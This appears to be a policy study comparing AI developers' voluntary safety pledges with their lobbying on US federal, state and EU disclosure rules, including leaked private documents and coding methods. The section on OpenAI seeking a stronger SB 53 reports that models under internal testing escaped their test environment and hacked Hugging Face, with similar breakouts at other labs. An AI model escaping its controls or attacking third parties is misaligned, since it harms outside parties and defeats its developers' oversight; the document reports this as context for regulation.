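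The questions had to cover the company's training plans, the ownership and protection of its model weights, the results of its red-team tests, and anything it had done to fix the problems those tests found. The bureau could also ask about other safety and national security matters. After its first report, a company would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

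None of this would have reached the public. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Act forbids officials to publish this information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) contrasted the proposed rule with the voluntary commitments, which let companies decide what to share and when. The rule would have let officials choose the questions and carried civil and criminal penalties. Officials had already conducted one compulsory survey of developers, in January 2024.

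### What the letters asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI sent the bureau their own letters. Bullock reports that Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times, and asked for more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI went a bit further, asking the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to make sure that safe and reliable AI remained available. None of the leading laboratories that commented objected to compulsory reporting itself.

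Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source AI, also filed a letter, though it was not one of the developers the rule targeted.

Three business associations asked for lighter reporting requirements than Anthropic did, although an association's letter may not reflect every member's view. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* called for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked for one or two reports a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main general business lobby, asked for only one.

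By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked the bureau to expand the quarterly reports to give a more accurate picture of red-teaming and safety practices. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to the rule's legal basis, arguing that the government should not use an emergency law in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence production.

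| Commenter | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two reports a year; more time for answers; clearer definitions; secure handling |
| OpenAI | Standardised questions limited to national security; limits on how officials use the answers |
| CCIA | One or two reports a year; 60 days for answers; exemption from public records requests; consultation on the questionnaire |
| SIIA | One or two reports a year; less data; alignment with other countries' rules |
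| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | One report a year; exemption from public records requests; clearer guidance |
| Chaudhry | Wider quarterly reports; a confidential channel for company workers; a register of large collections of chips |

Whether companies report once or twice a year matters because each notice would cover only the following six months. Under the bureau's plan, companies would have filed every three months, so officials would have had two chances to hear about most planned training runs. Two notices a year would still cover the whole year, but one would leave half of it uncovered, and a company could plan a model, train it and perhaps release it before its next report was due. The bureau could have fixed this by requiring each notice to cover a full year, but none of the three associations suggested it.

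All three associations argued that the bureau had underestimated the work. The bureau expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to affect at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce treated 333 hours as the most the bureau expected any company to spend. But it was the lowest possible average, because it assumed that all 15 companies would qualify. If only five had qualified, the average would have been 1,000 hours. The associations may still have been right, since a report would have needed staff from computing, testing, forecasting and legal teams, but none of them offered its own figure for the bureau to answer.

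The proposal already promised most of the secrecy requested in the filings. The Defense Production Act bars publication of the reports, so it probably also protected them from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US public records law. The bureau could easily have stated this explicitly.

The letters dwell on timing and storage, but the bureau had specifically asked for comments on the schedule, data handling and technical thresholds, so this focus does not show hostility to the rule. None of the three associations asked the bureau to drop the central duty to report red-team results, which is significant because they were responding to a draft. SIIA did ask for a narrower survey, and for questions that recognised the limited role of outside evaluators, who it said can seldom judge whether a model is suitable for release.

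### No final rule, and no reply to the letters

In October 2024, Bullock thought the bureau would probably adopt an amended version unless the next administration abandoned the plan. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act still gave the government power to collect the information, but no order required the bureau to use it. The bureau appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal.

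It therefore never had to explain which comments it accepted. Du and colleagues scored letters to the securities regulator by looking for citations in the final rule, but nobody can score these letters that way. Nor can anyone tell whether the laboratories would have stayed so calm about a final version that granted none of their requests.

The letters do show what the companies would accept at the time. The bureau would have kept the reports secret, so the relevant promise is the one to share information with governments, not the one to publish. Anthropic's letter supports a legal duty at least as strong as that promise. Anthropic requested reports every six months, which presupposes a duty to report, whereas the 2023 text set no schedule. OpenAI's letter supports a narrower duty, because the promise covered risks to trust and safety generally and OpenAI wanted questions only about national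 security. That counts only slightly against OpenAI, since the law behind the rule concerned national defence.

### Did the companies publish what they promised?

Comparing promises with filings cannot show whether a company kept its promises. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept theirs by looking for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, for each of the 16 signatories.

Their results on disclosure vary enormously with the audience and the subject.

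| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps market the model. Even OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the federal AI Safety Institute access to their models, and both wrote to the Commerce Department about its proposed reporting rule. The rule would have required less change from them than from a company with no such agreement, which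 may partly explain their calm response.

The government figure probably understates how much officials learned. The January 2024 survey was compulsory and confidential, so a company's answers would not appear in the public documents that Wang and colleagues searched. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. A company that had taken a visible step towards a vague promise got the point even if it was also doing things that worked against that promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

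The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, averaged 74 percent across all indicators, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed that September. These gaps don't show that joining the forum or signing early made companies more open. The forum's members are the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports, and some of the later signatories mainly build on other companies' models, so parts of the pledge don't fit them well.

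The study also gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The lower one must be right, because eleven companies scored zero on the three indicators, three met two each, and the remaining two can have met only one each. The total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

The study's evidence predates the 2025 lobbying over state disclosure laws, so OpenAI's score of 83 percent can't be used to judge the letters it later sent to California.

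### Asking Congress to override the states

Trade groups joined OpenAI and other companies in asking the White House in early 2025 for federal law to override state AI laws. The Hill quoted Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association calling state-by-state rules a "compliance nightmare". The association wanted voluntary national standards led by industry.

These letters, including OpenAI's from March 2025, came too early to count as opposition to the disclosure laws that followed. New York's RAISE Act was still a bill that month, and California's SB 53 did not yet include a requirement for public safety reports. On 9 July, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that added this requirement (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

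Pre-emption is also compatible with strong disclosure rules, depending on what replaces the state laws. In early summer 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article that June. He proposed a national requirement that frontier developers publish their testing policies, and accepted that such a standard could then supersede state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its budget bill.

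Amodei's version would have turned much of the 2023 pledge into federal law. OpenAI's March version asked for relief from state laws without offering mandatory reports in return. If Congress had adopted it, the company's promise to publish would have remained, but no American frontier AI law would have required the company to keep it. A researcher who recorded only "supports pre-emption" would give both proposals the same code. A second code, for whether the company wants a federal duty to publish in place of the state one, would distinguish them.

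### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, give the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 requires less than the 2023 pledge in one respect, because its risk assessments cover catastrophic risks but not matters such as bias.

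According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

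Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. It pointed out that it and other leading laboratories already published such frameworks and reports, and argued that without a law, they could be tempted to cut back to compete. This is a direct argument for turning a pledge into a legal duty, which also suits a company that already bears the cost of reporting.

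OpenAI's 12 August letter to the governor fits its pledge less well. OpenAI proposed two alternative ways to comply, signing a framework such as the EU code of practice or making a safety agreement with a federal agency, and both rely mainly on confidential disclosure. A federal testing agreement does not require anyone to publish anything, and under the EU code developers send their fullest reports to officials in Brussels. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements while disclosing much less to the public than SB 53 would require.

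OpenAI's letter to the governor is hard to code. Its proposal would in practice have made public reporting optional for any developer that chose one of the other routes. But OpenAI did not ask the governor to let companies keep their test results secret, and its own promise to publish would have remained in place. "Supports a narrower duty" is the fairest label if the coder treats the alternative routes as part of the duty, but a coder who looks only at compulsory publication could reasonably choose "opposed".

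The final law moved slightly towards OpenAI's position by allowing the emergency services office to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. OpenAI welcomed this as a path towards harmony with federal policy. It's unclear whether the company's letter influenced the change, since other companies and associations were lobbying for similar ones. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions.

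### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily.

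The gap comes from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at another company in which data is stolen but no one is injured can fall outside all of these categories.

On 21 August OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law.

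OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it would exclude a model that broke through its developer's own defences and went no further. A regulator would want to hear about that kind of near miss before a third party is harmed. Still, the request goes beyond what OpenAI promised in 2023, when the joint text included no deadline or procedure for reporting incidents.

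The company made the request in a LinkedIn post, not a filing, and left legislators only ten days to act that year. California's legislature had to finish its work by the end of August, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto what it passed (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

OpenAI had strong reasons to change its position. It had just experienced an incident that the law did not cover, it was under public pressure over its safeguards, and a broader duty would apply to its competitors too. Its position had already begun to shift before the hack became public. Earlier in July, OpenAI had listed published frameworks and incident reports among the elements that every state should adopt.

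### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Anthropic took no official position on the bill. Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote on X that the bill was too broad and that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies, but he did not dispute the duty to publish. The bill's sponsor replied that it did not apply to small companies, since it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their models.

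Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted a federal standard, but they did so in statements to the press and on social media rather than in filings.

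The companies therefore became more supportive as the bill became weaker. They accepted New York's disclosure duties once these resembled the ones they already faced in California. That fits their complaint about conflicting state rules, but it fits a preference for lighter rules equally well. The amended bill still required them to publish their frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, so they did not avoid disclosure.

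The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around the same subjects: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi finds that California's SB 53 inspired the other two. The more the state laws resemble one another, the harder it is to justify overriding them as a patchwork, although differences in deadlines and definitions still create compliance work.

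### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after independent experts had spent nearly a year drafting it. About a thousand participants, including the main developers, could comment on the drafts. Most of their written comments stayed private, so researchers can't compare them with the companies' pledges as they can with letters in an American docket. SIIA did mention the draft code publicly, in a letter to the Commerce Department that asked American officials to align their reports with it.

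The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, a company keeps documentation about each model and supplies it to the EU's AI Office on request and to businesses that build on the model. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, developers send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and tell it about serious incidents. They publish summaries of the framework and report only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

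OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code does not conflict with its 2023 promise to publish a report with each significant new model, because the code mostly concerns reports to officials and business customers. xAI never joined the 2023 commitments, but it promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it manages severe risks, and the one chapter of the code it accepted covers those risks.

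Google signed the code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. He didn't object to publishing safety results. A researcher classifying these statements should therefore record the signature as acceptance of the code's duties and the complaint as a request to narrow them.

### Trade secrets, security and duplicate reports

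Trade secrets are a reasonable ground for limiting what a company must publish, since a detailed account of how it trained its model could save a rival months of work. But SB 53 already lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they describe the kind of material they removed, explain why and keep the full version for five years. A company that wants a narrower law for this reason needs to explain why redaction isn't enough. It might answer that officials could later dispute its redactions, a legal risk it doesn't face with a voluntary report.

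Security concerns are a better argument for keeping reports confidential than for requiring fewer of them. The 2023 signatories never promised to publish instructions for attacks, and the Seoul text exempts information that would increase risk. Companies can still disclose some information about their security. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had disclosed something on each of their three indicators for protecting model weights, although that doesn't prove the disclosures were harmless.

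Confidential reports carry their own risk, because they can be stolen from the government. An office holding red-team results and security plans from every leading developer would attract spies. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information and warned against emailing sensitive material. The Commerce proposal told companies to email their quarterly notices, but it left the method for submitting the much more sensitive answers to later instructions. The bureau could have met the objection by setting up a secure portal, without dropping any questions.

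The case about duplicate reports is strongest after an incident, when one event can start several clocks.

| Rule | To the public | To a government in confidence | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never final) | Nothing | Quarterly notices, then answers within 30 days | No separate duty |
| California's SB 53 | A framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of the risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
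| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Filings to a new state office | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | A framework and a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The engineers trying to contain the problem often have to write these reports too. Definitions also differ between governments, so lawyers may have to decide for each one whether the event counts. A common form and deadline would save the engineers work without withholding information from officials.

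A developer can publish one framework and one model report for readers everywhere, so avoiding duplication doesn't justify giving the public less information. To avoid duplicate reports to governments, one government could reasonably accept a report made to another, if the other requires as much. SB 53 sets that condition for accepting federal incident reports. OpenAI's 2025 proposal had no such condition for public reports, so a developer could have qualified by signing an agreement that left the public with less information.

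## What do companies say through trade groups and in private?

A company chooses which comment letters to sign. It can also let its trade association raise an objection, fund a nonprofit that writes to the same agency, or send officials a paper that never appears in a public docket. A researcher who reads only signed public letters will miss these positions, which may be more hard-line than the signed ones.

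Two private documents from AI developers have become public: a 2022 paper by OpenAI and a 2026 draft bill by Anthropic. In both, the company asked for lighter rules than its public statements would suggest. In OpenAI's case, however, most of those statements came months after the paper.

### Grants to nonprofits that comment on the same rules

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand and colleagues studied US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 to find out whether nonprofits that take a company's money later write to agencies in its support. Officials may trust a nonprofit's comment more than a company's because the nonprofit has no obvious stake in the company's profits, and officials often don't know about the grant.

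In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable credit for poor and minority families. A year later, both wrote to a banking regulator to warn that the down payment requirements in a new mortgage rule would shut out borrowers. The institute may well have believed this anyway, and the researchers don't accuse either organisation of deception.

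The researchers looked for such pairs across the whole government, starting with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 lists. They found charitable foundations for 532 of them. A foundation must list its grants above $5,000 on a public tax form, so the researchers could match recipients' names to those on comments at regulations.gov, the government's main comment website. Their final data cover 892 companies and 11,002 grant recipients that commented at least once.

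They also measured how similar two comments were. Software turned each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, giving rare words more weight and treating words that often occur together as related. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the similarity of comments a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two comments with the same mix of words score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0. The method ignores word order, so "must publish" and "must not publish" look almost alike.

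In a given year, a particular company and nonprofit commented on the same rule in only 0.175 percent of cases. When the researchers compared each pair with itself over time, a grant in that year or the year before was associated with a 76 percent higher chance that both commented on the same rule. The increase was 46 percent in their strictest model, which also accounted for how active each organisation was that year.

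The two comments were also more alike after a recent grant, by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), or 6.1 percent when the researchers compared each pair with itself. If the scores followed a bell curve, this small change would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

When a company and a recent recipient of its grants had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about 33 percent more often.

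### Did the grants cause any of this?

Bertrand and colleagues distinguish a "comments-for-sale" explanation, in which a nonprofit changes its position for money, from a more innocent one, in which a company funds a nonprofit that already agrees with it. Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time rules out long-standing agreement as the cause, but not the possibility that the company noticed they agreed on a new issue just before it made the grant. Even if the nonprofit already agreed, officials may be misled, because they don't know that the company helped to pay for a nonprofit that seems independent.

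The evidence that grants change what nonprofits write is the weakest of the three. The 6.1 percent figure is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. The researchers also counted negative words to check whether grant recipients were using their donors' vocabulary to argue the opposite. They found no sign of this, but they also found no sign that recipients' comments moved closer in tone to their donors'. Counting negative words is a crude test, since a comment that calls a rule too strict and one that calls it too weak can both be negative.

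The main worry about the finding on the agency's response is unrecorded contact between the company and officials. Adjusting for how much each company spent on lobbying the agency hardly changed the result, but spending is a poor guide to what a lobbyist said. The citation result also shrinks, and partly loses significance, when the sample includes agencies that seldom name anyone. An agency can also discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it.

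The effect could be larger than the researchers found, because they could not trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly. A company that wanted to hide its involvement might prefer such gifts.

The data end in 2016, when OpenAI was a year old and Anthropic did not exist, so they can't show that AI developers use grants in this way. But they are a good reason to check who funds a nonprofit before treating its letter as independent support for a developer.

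### Does a trade association's letter count as its members' position?

A trade association's ties to its members are public but hard to interpret. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* lists the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents of SB 53. An AI developer that belonged to either group but wrote no letter of its own would look neutral in a study of signed letters.

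A company that says it is neutral may mean it, even if its trade association takes a side. Members negotiate an association's position, and those with the most at stake tend to push hardest while others go along. The resulting letter can be harsher than most members would have written alone, or milder if members disagree and staff settle for vague wording. In 2024, for instance, three associations wanted lighter federal reporting than Anthropic had requested for itself. Some groups deny that companies control them. The Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners have included Amazon and Google, says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

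AI policy researchers have no agreed standard for attributing a trade group's letters to its member companies. InfluenceMap's relationship score for climate lobbying uses whether a company sits on the group's board and whether it has publicly disagreed with the group. A simple set of rules for AI letters could use the same two facts.

| The company's link to the association's letter | How a researcher could record it |
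|---|---|
| It signed the letter or endorsed it in its own filing | As the company's own position |
| It had a seat on the board, or on the committee that drafted the letter, and did not object | As a probable position, in a separate column |
| It was an ordinary member and said nothing | As membership only |
| It publicly disagreed about the same practice | As the company's own stated position, without the association's |

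A company's seat on a trade group's board is stronger evidence that it supports the group's letter when the board has ten members rather than a hundred. Because companies join and leave trade groups, the comparison should use the membership list from the date of the letter.

A company that disagrees with its trade group should say specifically where, and its dissent means most while officials are still deciding. A general remark that it doesn't share all the group's views is easy to make, but officials can't learn from it which positions the company rejects. In 2009, Apple left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Nike gave up its board seat over the same dispute but remained a member. Researchers should not attribute the Chamber's later climate letters to either company, though its letters on other subjects might still be some evidence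 of Nike's position.

The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has pledged to publish its test results and files nothing on a bill that would require this. It belongs to four associations that oppose the bill and has a board seat at one. Counting only letters the developer signed would give no contradictions, counting every membership would give four, and the rules above would give one probable contradiction. A single association letter could also count as six contradictions if six developers belong to the association. A study should therefore report its results with and without associations, along with the number of separate letters they are based on.

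### OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act

In September 2022 OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to officials at the European Commission and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The public learned of it in June 2023, when TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests (Perrigo, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023).

The draft AI Act imposed strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI worried that its general-purpose models would fall into this category automatically. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, although it accepted that people could use GPT-3 for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose, rather than on the company that built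 it.

In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It wanted them to rely instead on a separate duty to label AI-generated content. It also wanted developers to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. Finally, it asked for exceptions in employment and education for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check.

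OpenAI described its own safeguards at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read this as OpenAI asking to be trusted to regulate itself. He told Perrigo that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse when someone proposes to make those measures a legal minimum. His criticism fits OpenAI's stance on the high-risk category, but it is less fair on labelling, where OpenAI pointed officials to a legal duty that matched one of its own practices.

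An OpenAI spokesperson replied that European policymakers had asked for the paper, that it addressed the draft Act as it stood then, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. The spokesperson added that the company supported the EU's goal of making sure that companies build and use AI safely.

OpenAI's main public commitment in September 2022 was a short list of best practices for deploying language models, which it had issued that June with the developers Cohere and AI21 Labs. The list covered matters such as preventing misuse but did not promise support for any law. A coder should therefore record the paper as opposing the high-risk category, but not as contradicting a pledge.

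OpenAI's leaders called for regulation in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman testified to the Senate that May, then toured world capitals and called for global rules. These statements don't strictly conflict with the paper, because someone could want licences for the most capable models and still think GPT-3 was not high-risk.

The spokesperson's point about timing is limited, though, because OpenAI was still objecting to the Act. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that Altman said on 24 May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, then wrote two days later that it had no plans to leave. Altman also told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. Anyone following the news that month could have known that OpenAI disliked the law, but the public could not see which clauses it had asked officials to remove. The clearest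 difference between the two audiences is therefore that officials received more detail.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful models in a separate category with fewer duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". PYMNTS goes further and writes that the company "successfully argued" its case. But larger companies had made similar arguments, so nobody can tell how much this paper influenced the text. The June text was also only Parliament's negotiating position, and the final Act of 2024 gave developers of general-purpose models duties of their own.

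### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The bill would have required independent evaluators to check developers' models. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

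Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only for a foreseeable and imminent danger involving a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could have suspended a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child safety and civil rights laws in place.

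Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves, whereas FRONTIER would license the people who judge a developer's safety plans. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that these self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits".

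Hashim also objects that a dangerous model would be very hard to stop. FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of not issuing an order.

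Two other common complaints about Anthropic's draft, over its thresholds for harm and its pre-emption of state laws, largely apply to FRONTIER too. FRONTIER sets the same thresholds and overrides many state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the sweeping pre-emption in the proposal behind FRONTIER bad enough to outweigh the benefits. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which FRONTIER does not do. But the draft was stronger than FRONTIER in places, and Hashim praises its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

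Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but added that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length, rejects much of it, and argues that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and let the developer challenge the order in court afterwards.

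Anthropic's public framework of June 2026 is the right document to compare with the draft, because Cimino described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language.

| Subject | Anthropic's public position | The circulated draft |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Several options, including agency action and an optional rule that the agency go to court for every remedy | Court approval for every block |
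| Quality of evaluators | Agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| State laws | Narrow pre-emption, in return for a very strong federal standard | Broad pre-emption that Anthropic later agreed to revise |

The draft does not contradict the framework on blocking, since the framework listed court approval as one option. But Anthropic showed the public a range of options and then sent legislators one of the most restrictive. A coder should record the draft's position on evaluators as support for a narrower duty. The draft and the framework differ most clearly on pre-emption, as Anthropic largely admits.

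Dario Amodei defended the company in a long post on X on 7 December. He had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation of the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). In the post, Amodei maintains that Anthropic advocates the same positions in every setting as it publishes, but he also writes that the draft's pre-emption clause was too broad. These claims can both be true of what the company intended but not of the text that congressional staff received, and a coder has only the text. The draft still counts as official even though Amodei had not read it, because Anthropic's own policy team wrote it and sent it to legislators.

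Amodei also argues that requiring court approval may prove stricter than it sounds. He writes that an agency with unlimited power to block a model never has to justify itself and may approve models carelessly, whereas one that must convince a judge has to do rigorous work. This is plausible for routine decisions but less convincing in an emergency. Mowshowitz's alternative would also make officials defend their order before a judge, though later.

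### Why leaked documents are a poor sample

Private lobbying doesn't always weaken safety rules. In May 2025 Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Amodei publicly opposed the same measure the following month. The report attracted attention because Anthropic was defying the White House. Private requests that match what everyone expects are less likely to be leaked or reported.

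This can badly distort a count. Suppose AI developers sent officials 100 private documents, and 10 of them contradicted a pledge. If half the contradictory documents became public but only one in 30 of the others did, researchers would see five contradictory documents and three consistent ones, a contradiction rate of 63 percent instead of the true 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

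The sample could also make companies look better than they are. Anyone can request documents from the European Commission, and a company that knows this can make its boldest requests in conversation instead of in writing. When three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, the official record covered their concern about the high-risk category in a few lines. Perrigo learned more about the conversation only from an anonymous Commission source. American lobbying reports are no more detailed. According to Bertrand and colleagues, they list the client, the payment, the topic and the agency, but not what the lobbyist asked for.

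Access rules also affect which documents become public. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so no request could have produced Anthropic's draft, which became public through a leak. Papers that companies send to agencies and to Brussels are therefore easier to find than those they send to American legislators, who have written most of the serious proposals on frontier AI.

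Researchers could avoid relying on what journalists or leakers found interesting by asking one government office for every document that any AI developer sent it about one law over a fixed period, and publishing all of them. The requests would still miss conversations, and officials would probably black out some passages. Leaked documents are still worth coding, separately from open filings, but they should not be used to rank companies, because Google or Meta may have sent similar papers that nobody has leaked.

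## When is a mismatch strategic?

A mismatch is strategic if it arises because a company gains by telling different audiences different things. Comparing a pledge with a filing can show that they differ, but not why. Several innocent explanations are possible, and each would leave different traces, so a researcher can often rule some out.

None of the AI cases so far proves a strategic mismatch. The best candidate is the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, because legislators and the public had different texts at the same time. OpenAI's shifts on testing and disclosure look more like the company openly adjusting to changing politics.

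### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a company has promised to publish its safety test results, then files a letter opposing a law that would require it to.

The promise and the law may cover different practices. For example, the company may have promised a summary, while the law requires the full data. If so, the mismatch should disappear when a coder codes each practice in the two texts separately, and the company should accept a law that requires only the summary.

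A company that has changed its mind can be expected to tell every audience its new position from about the same date, give a reason, and revise the old promise. A change of mind is a poor explanation if the company is still advertising the promise to customers months after its comment letter.

If different teams wrote the letters and the safety commitments without talking to each other, we should expect some letters to ask for less than the company had promised and others to ask for more. We should also expect the company to correct a mismatch fairly readily once someone points it out.

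A company that prefers voluntary measures on principle can be expected to oppose mandatory ones even when a law would not burden it or would mainly burden its competitors. It can be expected to say so in public as well as in its comment letters, and to keep publishing its results when no law requires it.

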